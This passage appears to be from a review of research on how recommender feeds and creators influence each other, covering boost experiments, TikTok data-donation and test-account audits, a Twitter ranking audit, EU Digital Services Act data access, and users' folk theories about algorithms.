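Hu and colleagues add that the most active viewers, who make up fewer than 2% of the total but account for 42% of watching time, were worse off when small creators disappeared. But the figures imply that this group's watching time fell by about 0.1%, which could be due to chance. Only the difference between active and less active viewers is statistically significant.

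The researchers' explanation is that active viewers want variety and small creators provide it. They cite a concentration index that equals 1 for a creator who sticks to one topic and falls as topics multiply. Over one week, it averaged 0.10 for small creators and 0.15 for others. An index of 0.10 would mean that the typical small creator covered at least ten topics in a week, which is implausible because most small creators post nothing for two weeks. The average probably counts silent creators as zeros, in which case small creators may look varied only because they post so rarely. Better evidence is that active viewers watched slightly fewer categories of video when the platform removed half of the small creators' work.

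#### What established creators do to everyone else

Extra visibility can also affect people whose own posts don't receive it. *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, reports an eight-day experiment run in January 2021 with a video platform they call Platform V. For a random 10% of users, the platform stopped recommending a random 15% of its most popular creators. These were fewer than 0.05% of all creators, but the average popularity of the creators those users saw fell by about a quarter.

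The users watched 1.34% less and uploaded 2.71% more videos. Zeng and colleagues think that seeing very popular creators discourages people from posting by making the competition look too strong. A simpler possibility is that people who watch less have more time to film. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it made both the feed less absorbing and its creators less intimidating. An experiment that made the feed duller but kept the same mix of popular and unpopular creators would help separate them.

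Together, the two viewer experiments show that attention is very unevenly distributed. Removing half of the videos from 99% of creators did not reduce watching time on one platform, while removing a few hundredths of a percent of creators reduced it by more than 1% on Platform V. A ranking that maximises watching time is therefore likely to favour established creators. If such a ranking also discourages viewers from posting, as Zeng and colleagues found, a platform that measures only watching time will not detect the effect.

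### The first few reactions

Economists would expect attention to have diminishing returns, with the tenth like mattering less than the first. In *Paying Attention*, Srinivasan (2023) tried to estimate the full "attention labor supply curve," which shows how many posts a person makes at each level of attention.

One study used about two billion Reddit posts to compare people around the time of their first "viral" post with people around a randomly chosen ordinary post. It set a low threshold for going viral, 21 net upvotes, which puts a post in the top fifth. In the month after a viral post, people posted 183% more per day than before, going from about one post a month to about three. Upvotes beyond the threshold made little difference, and posts with 21 to 26 upvotes had about the same effect as posts with more than 531. Among 9,000 TikTok creators, going viral raised posting by 190%, and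 greater popularity beyond that point again made little difference.

Nobody chose at random who went viral, so something other than the added visibility could have caused the increase in posting. Srinivasan reasonably argues that steadily growing skill is unlikely to explain a sudden jump that fades over a month. But a burst of enthusiasm could explain it, since someone who has just become absorbed in a forum might write better posts and more of them for a few weeks. In his data, posting rose slightly in the two days before the viral post, as it would during a burst of enthusiasm.

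So he also ran an experiment. He created more than a thousand Reddit accounts and used them to post short, positive comments, written by a language model, on randomly chosen new posts in 12 forums such as r/Cats and r/MildlyInteresting. He did not tell the recipients that a machine had written the comments, but the accounts were new, with random names, no profile pictures and no posts of their own, and some readers suspected bots. Three added comments led recipients to post about 15% more over the next week, but six had no effect.

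Srinivasan attributes the second result to readers' reactions: when there were six comments, readers downvoted them more often and accused more of them of coming from bots. He proposed this after seeing the result, so it is a guess, though a reasonable one. The experiment supports the claim that a little attention can make people post more. It is weaker evidence of how posting changes as attention increases, because it tested only two amounts and one of them failed.

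#### Artists on the front page

*Effects of Attention and Recognition on Engagement, Content Creation and Sharing* (Huang and Narayanan, 2020) found the same pattern in a very different setting. Behance is Adobe's network where artists and designers show their portfolios, and its curators choose about 50 projects a day to feature on the front page. In 2015, the researchers took 658 artists whose work the curators had already approved. They had one project by each of 329 artists featured during August and September, and held back the other 329 artists' projects until late October. The two groups differed only in when their projects were featured.

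Views of the featured artists' work rose by 43% in the first week and were still 25% higher in the fourth. The artists posted about twice as many projects in the first week, but there was no clear effect on posting after that. The researchers could also see how long a subset of 138 people used Adobe's design software. This rose by 28% in the first week, a borderline result which suggests that the artists were making new work as well as posting work they had already finished.

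The response came mainly from artists with little past recognition. Those in the lower half by past "appreciations", Behance's version of likes, posted well over twice as many projects as usual in the first week. In the upper half, only the most appreciated quarter posted more, and their 52% increase was of borderline statistical significance.

Featuring is a stronger signal than a silent boost, because the artist gets a permanent badge and Behance notifies their followers. Huang and Narayanan argue that the badge did not matter, since the extra views and appreciations statistically account for the whole change in behaviour. Their analysis cannot fully settle the question, because the artists who were proud of being chosen may also be the ones whose projects drew many views.

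#### Why the results differ so much

The effect at Facebook was far smaller than any of these. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (Lada, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company increased the reach of a random 2% of creators among their own followers. Likes rose by 26% and comments by 9%, but posting rose by only 0.19%.

| Source | Platform | Extra attention | Extra posting |
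|---|---|---|---|
| Lada and colleagues | Facebook | Likes +26%, comments +9% | +0.19% |
| Mummalaneni and colleagues | Twitter | Reactions +170% on average, median unchanged | +1.7% in the two weeks after |
| Hu and colleagues | Asian short-video platform | Exposure +266% | +5.9% during the boost |
| Srinivasan | Reddit | Three added comments | About +15% in the next week |
| Huang and Narayanan | Behance | Views +43% in the first week | About +100% in the first week, then no clear effect |

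The percentages are not directly comparable, because someone who posts once a month can double their output with one extra post, which is much harder for a daily poster. But the table suggests that a boost works best when it reaches people who had little attention before and when they notice it, as they easily would with three comments on a post. On Twitter, a multiplier most helped tweets that were already close to being seen, so the extra reactions went largely to people who already had plenty. The average across all creators therefore understates how much visibility matters to those who have almost none.

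### Ranking that keeps people posting

Some platforms have built this difference between creators into their ranking. Lada and colleagues explain the reasoning with two viewers and two creators. Each viewer can see one post now and one later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first creator's post is worth 0.8 to a viewer and the second creator's is worth 0.6. The first creator will not post again whatever happens. The second will post again if at least one person reacts. Enjoyment later counts nine-tenths as much as enjoyment now.

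If both viewers see the better post, the total is 1.6 and there is nothing to watch later. If one of them sees the second creator's post instead, the total is 1.4 now, and both viewers have a new post later, worth another 1.08. The platform does better by showing one viewer a slightly worse post. The attention subsidies in the model described earlier work similarly, but there the extra audience leads to a better post rather than an additional one.

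To apply this, Facebook needed to know which creators are like the second one. It learned this from the random boost, in three steps:

1. One model predicts how much a creator posts with a boost, from traits such as audience size and past activity.
2. Another predicts how much the same creator posts without one.
3. A third learns to predict the difference between the two from the same traits.

The third model gives each creator a score, and Facebook used the scores in ranking its feed. When the researchers divided creators by the model's most important trait, the boost raised posting by 1.5% in the responsive group and by 0.11% in the other. The uncertainty is large, at 1.1 percentage points either way for the responsive group.

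This ranking favours people whose posting depends on being seen. If two creators have equally good posts and equal audiences, but one would post every day even if nobody saw the posts, the other gets more reach. A creator who knew this could gain by going quiet whenever a post did badly, just as a strategic viewer skips a cat video to steer the feed. Lada and colleagues suggest training the model only on stable traits, such as follower counts, because creators who can't predict their reach may stop putting in effort. That would also make it hard to gain reach by going quiet. But a person's reach would then depend partly on how similar accounts behave, even if that person would behave differently.

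LinkedIn described a related system three years earlier. *Feedback Shaping* (Tu, Lo and colleagues, 2019) defines a creator's "feedback sensitivity" as how much one more reaction would raise the probability that they post in the next week. This sensitivity shrinks as reactions accumulate. If a first reaction raised someone's chance of posting from 5% to 6%, and a fiftieth hardly raised it at all, the ranking could encourage more posting by showing the next viewer a post from someone with no reactions. LinkedIn added feedback sensitivity to the score it already used for viewers' interest. Tu and colleagues say that posting rose significantly in online tests and that the feed did not get worse for viewers.

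LinkedIn estimated sensitivity from ordinary records of about 100 million active users, without a random boost. People in a sociable phase may both receive more reactions and post more, so the estimates could reflect mood rather than sensitivity, a risk Tu and colleagues acknowledge. The online tests don't depend on the estimates being right, though, because they compare outcomes with and without the new ranking.

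Mummalaneni and colleagues propose multiplying a tweet's ordinary score by 1 + λ*θ*, where *θ* is the author's estimated response to one more reaction, in minutes, and λ is a number the company picks. With λ at 0.5, the formula would multiply the score of a tweet from the average member of the top 1% by 2.18, and one from the average other user by 1.06. A responsive author's tweet could therefore outrank one that was twice as likely to please the viewer.

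In all these designs, the platform controls both halves of the loop. It measures how strongly creators respond to reach and distributes reach accordingly. Viewers only supply the attention, and none of the three papers describes telling them that a post appeared in their feed partly to encourage its author.

### More posts, or different ones?

Nearly all the evidence so far is about how much creators post. Where researchers looked at quality, they measured it by viewers' reactions. Likes per view didn't change in the Asian experiment, and the extra Reddit posts after a viral one scored about as well as earlier ones. On TikTok, likes per view rose by about a fifth after a creator went viral. None of these measures would show a creator moving from gardening to politics, or from patient explanation to insults, if the rate of likes stayed the same.

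Two experiments on how recognition changes creators' work found conflicting results. In *Novelty in Content Creation*, Huang, Kaul and Narayanan had randomly chosen artists on a digital art network receive recognition for their work, then used image-recognition software to measure how much their next pieces differed from earlier ones. Recognised artists made work that was more novel relative to both the recognised piece and their own past work. Mummalaneni and colleagues cite an experiment by Gordon Burtch and others in which Reddit users who received an award went on to make posts similar to the one that won it.

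The two findings may both be right. An artist with a portfolio has a reason to show range, perhaps to clients, and a Reddit user whose joke went well has a reason to tell another like it. But this explanation was proposed after the results were known, and two studies are too few to test it. Neither study examined tone or used a feed's ranking as the reward. A higher rank differs from an award because it shows only that more people reacted, not that someone admired the work.

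The big boosts can also be expected to change how much creators post and little else. Twitter multiplied the score of every tweet by a boosted person, whatever it said, and the Asian platform did the same with videos. This rewards posting in general but gives creators little reason to prefer one subject or tone over another. Ordinary ranking, by contrast, gives more reach to posts that people react to, so creators can compare their posts and see which kinds do better. To test effects on subject or tone, an experiment would have to make the boost depend on them. For example, a platform could randomly assign people to have only their angry posts or only their calm posts boosted, then check whether the two groups' later posts became more different in tone.

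Twitter's boost did not change which of a person's tweets did best, but by bringing in more reactions it could have made the differences between them easier to see. If creators follow such differences, boosted accounts that gained many reactions should have moved towards the subjects and tone of their own most successful tweets faster than similar accounts without a boost. Twitter may already have had some of the data to test this, but the test would need the text of the tweets, and the published analysis uses only counts.

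## What donated viewing histories and test accounts show

Twitter could run its sixteenfold boost because it controlled the ranking. Researchers without a platform's help mostly study live feeds in one of two ways. The first is data donation, in which people request a copy of their records from a platform and give it to researchers. European data protection law gives people a right to that copy, and TikTok lets users request it in the app. The second is to create test accounts and have a program run them according to a fixed script, for example watching every cooking video to the end and skipping everything else. Donated records show what real people saw and did over months, while test accounts show how the feed responds to behaviour the researchers chose.

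### A hundred TikTok histories

*Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) uses TikTok viewing histories donated by 100 people, each covering between 170 and 450 days. A history lists every video and when the person started it, so the gap before the next video gives a rough watching time. Donors saw an average of 332 videos a day. Nearly all of them were under 35. Collection ended before a US entity acquired TikTok, so the feed may work differently now.

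Earlier studies sorted videos by hashtag, which is unreliable. Two videos in this study were tagged #reddye, but one was about hair and the other about food colouring. Masood and colleagues instead used Video-LLaMA, a model that processes pictures and sound, to turn each of 2.65 million videos into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar videos. They then grouped the videos into 100 clusters, such as pets, make-up tutorials or people talking into microphones. Twelve clusters had no clear subject. To check the clusters, they showed 22 people two sets of videos at a time, only one of which came from a single cluster, and asked which set's videos were more alike. People chose the single-cluster set 85% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

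On an average day, a donor's feed covered about 52 clusters, but half of their watching time went to five. About four of those five were different the next day. Over six months, the median donor spent 21% of their time on their top five. Masood and colleagues conclude that the feed is narrow on any one day but broad over months.

Some of this pattern could be chance. 332 videos spread over 52 clusters average about six per cluster, so one long video could push a cluster into the day's top five. Picking a new top five each day will also make a day look narrower than half a year. Shuffling each person's videos across days and measuring the remaining turnover would show how much of the pattern is real. The figures are also based on watch time, which depends on both what the feed offered and what the person chose to finish.

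Over the months, people spent more time on the app and saw less popular videos. Masood and colleagues take this as a sign that the feed had learned people's narrower tastes. But they looked up the like counts after the donation, so the most recent videos had the least time to collect likes.

### After a like

Masood and colleagues found that the videos shown just after a like were less similar to the liked video than those shown just before it. This suggests that a like doesn't quickly steer the feed towards similar videos, although many users expect it to. The study covered about 83,000 likes and 40,000 shares, and measured how far each liked or shared video was, in content, from the videos shown just before and after it. On its scale, two gaming videos were 28 apart, and a gaming video and a concert video were about 58 apart.

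| Videos compared on each side | How much nearer the earlier videos were (likes) | How much nearer the earlier videos were (shares) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.60 | 5.34 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

They suggest that a run of similar videos makes people more inclined to like one, or that the system explores more after a like.

Almost all of the gap comes from the ten nearest videos. Multiplying each average for likes by the number of videos gives totals of 46, 39 and 35, so from about the eleventh video onwards, the videos after a like were very slightly nearer to it than the videos before it. TikTok's website loads videos in batches of five to eleven, so it had probably chosen some of the next ten before the person pressed "like".

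The comparison could also miss an effect of likes if people tend to press "like" towards the end of a run of videos on one subject. The feed would then move off the subject anyway, and a like might slow that drift without reversing it. Masood and colleagues could have checked this by looking at similar videos that the same people watched in full but did not like. Their result is good evidence against a visible swing within 100 videos, about a third of a day's viewing for these donors, but only weak evidence about slower effects.

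### Does a different feed change what people watch?

The same team asked 68 people to browse their own TikTok feeds on a computer for two ten-minute sessions. People rated content quality slightly higher when the session differed more from their viewing history, which Masood and colleagues interpreted as a taste for novelty. The small number of videos in a session, only about 28, could also explain the result. People who enjoy the videos watch each one for longer and so see fewer of them, and a session with fewer videos will differ more from a history of thousands by chance alone.

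In one of the two sessions, a browser extension secretly hid some videos at random. Hiding 5% made no difference to how engaging people found the session. Hiding 30% lowered the average rating from 5.26 to 4.79 out of 7 among the 34 people who had that version online. The analysis left out the 13 who had it on campus. The remaining videos should have been no worse on average, so Masood and colleagues infer that order matters, perhaps because TikTok spaces similar videos apart. Hiding that many videos might also have lowered the rating by making the page less smooth to use.

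The researchers also tried to predict from the donated histories whether a person would watch more than a tenth of a given video. Half of all views passed that mark, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their best model was right 70% of the time with information about the video's content and 66% of the time without it, so that information added little.

### How much of a feed follows from past behaviour

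*Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2024) draws on an earlier, larger collection of TikTok histories, with 9.2 million views from 347 people between 2020 and 2022. The researchers paid at least $5 for a viewing history and up to $20 for a full donation, and they caught 31 attempts to sell the same data again. Their advertisements targeted Americans, but 52% of the donors who answered the survey were in Africa. The sample is more varied than most, but it does not represent TikTok's users in any one country.

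Over donors' first 120 active days, their average daily time on the app rose from 29 minutes to about 50, and the share of videos they liked from accounts they did not follow roughly doubled. The share of videos they watched to the end stayed around 45%, though the researchers had expected it to rise as the system learned. They suggest that how people watch is hard to predict, or that TikTok deliberately mixes in videos people will skip. People might also skip more readily once they expect something better to come next. Every donor was still using TikTok, so the data exclude people who quit because their feed didn't keep their interest.

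Following accounts had a limited effect on how often those accounts appeared. Donors followed an average of 40 accounts on the first day and 350 after 120 days, but videos from followed accounts stayed at about 10% of what they watched.

Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, used the first thousand videos from each of 220 of these donors to estimate how much of a feed follows from past behaviour. They counted a video as personalised if, for example, it shared a hashtag or a creator with one of the last 50 videos that the person had liked or watched in full. A little over half of the videos qualified. But unrelated videos often share hashtags, so the researchers also shuffled videos between people's histories, and 20% still qualified. Allowing for such coincidences, they estimated that 30% to 50% of the videos were personalised.

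Vombatkere and colleagues then compared the people with the most and the least personalised feeds. The first group had liked 14% of their videos and the second 3%. Videos from followed accounts made up 30% of the first group's feeds and 2% of the second's. The groups differed less in how much of each video they watched, at 93% and 84%. The researchers conclude that following and liking matter most for personalisation.

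That conclusion is partly a result of the method. A later video can count as personalised because of the user's earlier likes and follows, so someone who likes more videos creates more chances for a match, even in a feed that ignores likes. A fairer test would define personalisation by content alone and then measure which habits predict it.

### Accounts that follow a script

Early audits with test accounts differed on which signal most influenced the feed. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 automated accounts and reported that watch time alone could steer the feed, sometimes into long runs of videos about depression. A year later, Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman found that following an account had the most influence.

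Kaplan and colleagues improved on these designs by copying accounts. They recorded what TikTok's phone app sent to the company's servers as a test account watched and skipped videos, then sent the same data from new accounts. The copies' feeds were statistically indistinguishable from the original's. The researchers could then make identical accounts behave differently, so any consistent difference between their feeds came from the behaviour.

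Each experiment had three stages of 200 videos. In the first, an account searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, and then watched every video on that topic in its main feed while skipping the rest. Cooking videos reached 44.5% of its feed, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. The corresponding figures were 44.5% and 1.5% for sports betting, and 38% and 1.5% for fitness.

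The second stage tested ways to remove the topic from the copies' feeds. In a preliminary test, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75% for accounts that marked each cooking video "Not Interested". In the main experiments, "Not Interested" worked better than skipping in 10 of 15 runs. TikTok puts that option in the share menu or behind a long press on the video, so many users may never find it.

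In the last stage, some copies started watching the topic again. Among copies that had been skipping it, the topic came back in 11 of 15 runs, meaning that they saw significantly more of it than copies that kept skipping. Among copies that had used "Not Interested", it came back in 5 of 15. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse and worry about people trying to avoid gambling videos. But watching betting videos to the end is a reason to recommend more of them, and a feed that didn't would be unresponsive to its user in a different way.

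| Source | Who watched | Link between the feed and past behaviour | Evidence on signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masood and colleagues | 100 donors | Half of a day's watching in five clusters, which soon change | No visible shift within 100 videos of a like or share |
| Zannettou and colleagues | 347 donors | About 10% of views from followed accounts | Following many more accounts did not raise that share |
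| Vombatkere and colleagues | 220 of the same donors | 30–50% of the first thousand videos | Following and liking, partly by definition |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Test accounts | 38–45% on the chosen topic after 200 videos | "Not Interested" usually beat skipping |

These results are more compatible than they seem. A test account starts with no history, so a couple of hundred consistent reactions are nearly all the data TikTok has on it. Masood's donors had about 39,000 videos in their histories on average, so one more like adds very little. A feed could therefore adapt quickly to a new user but slowly to changes in a regular user's tastes. None of these studies followed the same accounts for long enough to test this.

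### Which moved first?

A donated history records the order of events in the app, but it may not record what caused a change. Suppose a donor's feed fills with running videos in March and the donor watches more of them. TikTok may have tried out a few and the donor acquired a taste for them. Or the donor may have taken up running and lingered on the first such video, so TikTok showed more. Or a big marathon may have led more people to post and watch running videos that week. All three would leave the same rows in the file. Masood and colleagues could show that similar videos tend to come before a like, but not that those videos made the user want to like the next one. The file also leaves out the videos that TikTok considered but did not show.

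Test accounts remove this ambiguity by fixing the behaviour in advance, so any change that follows must come from the platform. But these accounts can't change their behaviour out of boredom or curiosity, as people do. Kaplan and colleagues point out that a real person who rejects cooking videos would probably find something else to watch, which would reshape the feed further, while their accounts never took up a new interest. Their study therefore measured how the feed responds to fixed behaviour, but not how behaviour changes in response to the feed, which entanglement also requires. The randomised experiments described earlier can separate cause from effect, though few of them measured both the feed's effect on users and users' effect on the feed.

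Researchers could use the copying technique to partly combine the two methods. With a donor's permission, they could load a long real history into several new accounts and have each account react differently to the next 200 videos. This would show how an established feed changes in response, but not how the donor would react to those changes.

### Whom Twitter's ranking made more visible

Comparing two orderings of posts at the same moment partly avoids this problem, because the viewer has no time to change. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues audited Twitter by comparing each person's ranked feed with a time-ordered one. They also recorded whose tweets appeared in the top ten places.

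| Account | Appearances in time-ordered feeds | Appearances in ranked feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 151 | 1,387 |
| Ron Filipkowski (political commentator) | 66 | 210 |
| The US president's official account | 206 | 295 |
| CNN | 365 | 119 |
| The New York Times | 529 | 135 |
| Reuters | 532 | 14 |

Musk, who owned Twitter, gained 1,236 appearances, and no other account gained more than 144. The newsletter Platformer alleged at the time that the company had deployed code to boost his tweets, which he denied. The counts fit the allegation, but outside auditors can't tell whether they came from a special boost or from his account's popularity.

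News organisations lost the most, partly because a time-ordered feed favours accounts that post as often as Reuters and the New York Times do. The ranked tweets also contained about a quarter as many links as the time-ordered ones. Not all large accounts gained, and the median author in the ranked feeds had about 93,000 followers, compared with 140,000 in the time-ordered feeds.

Ranking raised the share of right-leaning tweets among the political tweets that left-leaning users saw, from 8% in the time-ordered feed to 16% in the ranked one. For right-leaning users, left-leaning tweets made up 21% of political tweets in both feeds. Users said they did not want 22% of the political tweets in the ranked feed, compared with 16% in the time-ordered feed.

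When the researchers re-sorted each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted to see, the feed mainly showed fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility fell mostly because attacks on the reader's own side disappeared, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to show.

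The ranking algorithm also affects the time-ordered baseline because, as Milli and colleagues point out, people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. The audit therefore doesn't capture how earlier rankings have added to the accounts people follow.

Epstein and colleagues proposed a loop to explain why X's ranking favours posts that clash with users' values, although posts from the accounts people followed tended to match them. The clash was greater for Democrats than for Republicans, and Democrats' replies also went, on average, to posts that clashed with their values. X weights predicted replies heavily, so the researchers suggest that Democrats argue with posts they dislike, the system learns to show them more such posts, and they argue again. They say that nobody has yet tested this causally. The evidence on replies is also thin. Of the 961 likes, reposts and replies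 they recorded from 149 people, only about 65 were replies, based on the 6.8% share given earlier.

### What European law lets researchers obtain

The European Union's Digital Services Act could give researchers the platforms' own records. Article 40 requires services with more than 45 million users in the EU to give researchers access to data, according to notes on a lecture by the social scientist Katrin Weller (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). These services include TikTok, X and Meta's platforms. The European Commission added Reddit in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

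The largest platforms must publish yearly assessments of the risks their services create, along with reports by outside auditors. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library of these documents that researchers can search with an AI assistant. The documents contain the companies' accounts of their own systems, but no records of what users saw.

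Researchers' access to platform data is still patchy. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its duties on transparency and researcher access and gave the company six months, until January 2027, to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). Slovenia's regulator planned a briefing for 2 December 2026 to introduce researchers to the rules, as Hunsky (2026) announced in *AKOS*.

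What counts as data is also in dispute. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the Act nor the detailed rules for Article 40 defines the word, and argues that companies use the gap to offer anonymised totals in ready-made sets. Totals are of little use for studying entanglement. Researchers can use a donated history, despite its gaps, to see what one person saw before and after a like, but they can't learn this from the number of cooking videos that TikTok showed in France last week.

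Article 40 also covers research into "systemic risks" to the EU, which Bruns's notes describe as a broad category that includes elections, the protection of minors and discrimination. A study of whether a ranking hides posts by a minority would fit easily, but a study of why creators with few viewers stop posting might be harder to justify.

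## What people say they believe about the algorithm

A viewing history shows that someone skipped a video, but not whether they were bored or trying to get the app to stop showing similar ones. To learn why, researchers have to ask. They mostly hear folk theories, which are users' own explanations of how the algorithm works, right or wrong. These studies are good evidence that a belief exists and of what some people do about it. They are poor evidence of how common it is, because they are small and tend to attract people who already have something to say about algorithms.

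### Noticing that a feed is ranked

A decade ago, many Facebook users had no beliefs about the algorithm because they didn't know it existed. Bucher (2016), in *The algorithmic imaginary*, cites a 2015 study in which 62.5% of 40 users were unaware that Facebook curated their News Feed. Some had wrongly attributed what they saw to the habits or intentions of friends and family. In a survey of 464 users from the same year, 75% said they didn't think they saw everything their friends posted. These results can both be right, since users unaware of the algorithm might still think they missed posts by not scrolling far enough.

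To study people who had noticed the Facebook algorithm, Bucher searched Twitter for remarks about it between October 2014 and June 2015. She wrote to 47 people who had posted such remarks, and 25 agreed to be interviewed by email. They had generally become aware of the algorithm when it seemed to go wrong. Kayla, a student who had posted about being single and had browsed nursery decorations for a baby shower gift, got suggestions for both dating apps and pregnancy apps, side by side. Lena had moved from rural Texas to New York, and her feed was full of conservative posts and celebrity gossip.

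Several had changed their habits as a result. Lena posted more about the Democrats. Lucas, an engineer, liked and commented on friends' posts about things they cared about, to get those posts into more people's feeds. Jessa, a journalist, liked contradictory things to confuse the system.

Bucher argues that such habits also change the algorithm, because it learns from what people do. That is plausible, but her evidence covers only how people respond to the algorithm. She didn't examine anyone's feed, and the 25 people she studied felt strongly enough to tweet about an algorithm, so they are unlikely to be typical.

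### Rules for getting seen

Bucher's interviewees who wanted an audience had the most detailed theories. Michael, an independent musician, said that a post with no "buzz" in its first ten minutes sinks, and that the night he posts and the words he chooses also matter. He followed these rules when he announced his new album, but it got 35 plays and no downloads. Nora, a Canadian student, put the cutoff at five minutes and avoided posting on Fridays.

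The belief that a post's success depends on its likes in the first few minutes would look true even if Facebook had no such rule. A post that people like will usually collect likes early as well as late, so early likes would predict success whether or not they caused it.

Influencers have large followings and often earn money from them, so they have more reason than other users to understand the algorithm correctly. *Playing the visibility game* (Cotter, 2018) followed discussions among established and aspiring Instagram influencers, mainly in closed Facebook groups, from September 2017 to January 2018. Cotter did not interview them, so her questions couldn't influence what they said, but they may have kept their best tricks from competitors.

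They broadly agreed that likes and comments bring visibility, which brings more likes and comments, but they disagreed about how to get them. Some believed Instagram's algorithm could detect real relationships, so they answered comments and tried to make good pictures. Others believed relationships were easy to fake, and joined "pods", private groups whose members like and comment on each other's new posts. Some pods set a minimum number of words per comment so that the algorithm would count the comments as real.

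Cotter concludes that the ranking limits which tactics can work, and that influencers choose among those tactics according to what they think an influencer should be. She prefers "playing the visibility game" to the usual phrase "gaming the system", which puts the blame on influencers and draws scrutiny away from the company that wrote the rules.

Many influencers distrusted hearsay and ran what they called A/B tests, trying two approaches and comparing the results. An influencer who posts one picture with ten hashtags and another with thirty learns very little, because reach varies a lot between posts for other reasons. A meaningful comparison would need many posts per approach, in random order.

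### Being hidden for who you are

The influencers Cotter studied disagreed about the "shadowban", a penalty that supposedly hides someone's posts without their knowledge. Some thought that people who complained of one were just making posts that did badly. Others varied their hashtags to avoid being shadowbanned.

In *Algorithmic folk theories and identity* (2021), Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues heard from 15 American TikTok users who believed that the algorithm suppressed posts connected with certain races and ethnicities, larger bodies, disability, lower class status, LGBTQ identity, and political or social justice groups. Karizat and colleagues call this the Identity Strainer Theory, and describe people whose posts are not suppressed as having "algorithmic privilege". According to *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024), some users deliberately interacted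 with particular videos to find out what the algorithm prioritised.

Duffy and Meisner (2022), in *Platform governance at the margins*, interviewed 30 creators, most from marginalised groups or working in stigmatised genres, about losing visibility on TikTok, Instagram and other platforms. Platforms notified creators of some penalties. For example, TikTok removed a video of one creator, Jackie, holding a laundry basket because it mistook the underwear in the basket for nudity. Creators inferred other penalties from a sudden fall in views. They blamed moderators, hostile users who reported them, faulty software and the prejudices of programmers, often in combination.

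Their responses fell into four kinds:

- **Suppression:** they censored themselves in advance. Amber thought that she could not use "Black" as a hashtag, and someone had warned Jackie off "AsianWomen".
- **Experimentation:** they compared results. Jeet, who makes gaming videos, bleached his dark hair on a bet and thought that TikTok then showed his videos to more people, though he admitted that the videos might simply have improved.
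- **Circumvention:** they disguised what they were saying. Caroline spelled "sex" as "S-E-G-G-S".
- **Resignation:** they gave up. Greg, a voice actor, said that videos about race or politics nearly always brought him a violation, and he had more or less stopped making them.

Duffy and Meisner found some of these people through hashtags such as #shadowbanned and #censored. In the first round of interviews, many kinds of creator felt unfairly targeted, which suggests that the feeling is widespread among creators. The researchers therefore looked specifically for disadvantaged groups in later recruitment, using hashtags such as #TikTokhatesblackpeople. This was a sensible way to find people with experiences to describe, but it can't show that disadvantaged creators feel suppressed more often than others.

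Two cases support parts of these beliefs, though neither concerns how a feed ranks posts. Rena, who posts costume videos, complained that TikTok lets bigger creators get away with more, and documents leaked from Facebook in 2021 described its "cross check" programme, which applied looser rules to celebrities, politicians and journalists. TikTok apologised after the comedian Ziggi Tyler discovered that its Creator Marketplace, which arranges paid campaigns, was blocking the word "Black".

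The closest evidence on ranking is the Facebook audit described earlier, which linked the lower ranking of friends of another race to the system learning from users' quick reactions. If something similar happens on TikTok, the strainer theory would be right about the outcome, but creators who think that staff wrote their prejudices into the code would be wrong about the cause. Testing the theory would require TikTok's records of how many people it showed comparable videos to, which none of these studies had.

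Creators can also object to how they are seen. *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?* extends the strainer theory with accounts from Black femme creators on TikTok, who said the platform fitted them into stereotypes.

### The feed as a portrait

Viewers tend to ask whether the feed understands them. In *The Algorithmic Crystal*, Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 students at three Californian universities and colleges. Most believed that TikTok was learning who they were from what they watched, and they judged it by how well it kept up with them. One woman used Instagram's Explore page less and less because it kept showing her Disney posts from a phase she had outgrown. The crystal in the title is a metaphor for a feed in which people see many sides of themselves, some of which they also see in strangers.

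Some students tried to correct the algorithm's picture of them. A white woman who noticed that TikTok was showing her mostly white people began liking videos by Black creators. A few others thought the picture was accurate but disliked what it showed, such as an appetite for videos of snack food.

The most common theory is that engaging with a kind of post brings more of it. Lee and colleagues point out that many of these systems do work this way. The evidence in the previous section supports the theory better for watching than for liking, so the student who liked videos by Black creators may have changed her feed mainly by watching them.

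People from minorities describe this correcting as steady work. Ellen Simpson and colleagues (2022) studied how LGBTQ+ users "tame" TikTok and called the process domestication, the term Gillespie took from Silverstone. Milton and colleagues say that people found support in feeds that reflected them but struggled to make sense of the algorithm. *We're not all construction workers* (2024), based on interviews with 19 Latinx TikTok users and a survey of 59, found that people built feeds that affirmed their identity, but stereotypes and violent videos interrupted them.

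For *Taming TikTok*, Dai, Hajiyeva and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people of colour aged 19 to 27, who reported using "Not Interested", choosing carefully what to engage with, and resetting their feeds. They also complained of suppression, yet videos representing people of colour were the kind they saw most often. Both can be true, because a viewer's feed can be full of creators like themselves while those creators reach hardly anyone else. Neither the viewer nor the creator can see enough to tell whether this is happening.

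### Six ways of losing track

Milton and colleagues' workshops, held between March and July 2024, dealt with what happens when this work fails. The 21 participants had diagnosed or self-reported depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. In groups of two to four, they arranged their experiences on a board by how often each one happened and how much they liked it, then designed a platform that would be better for their mental health.

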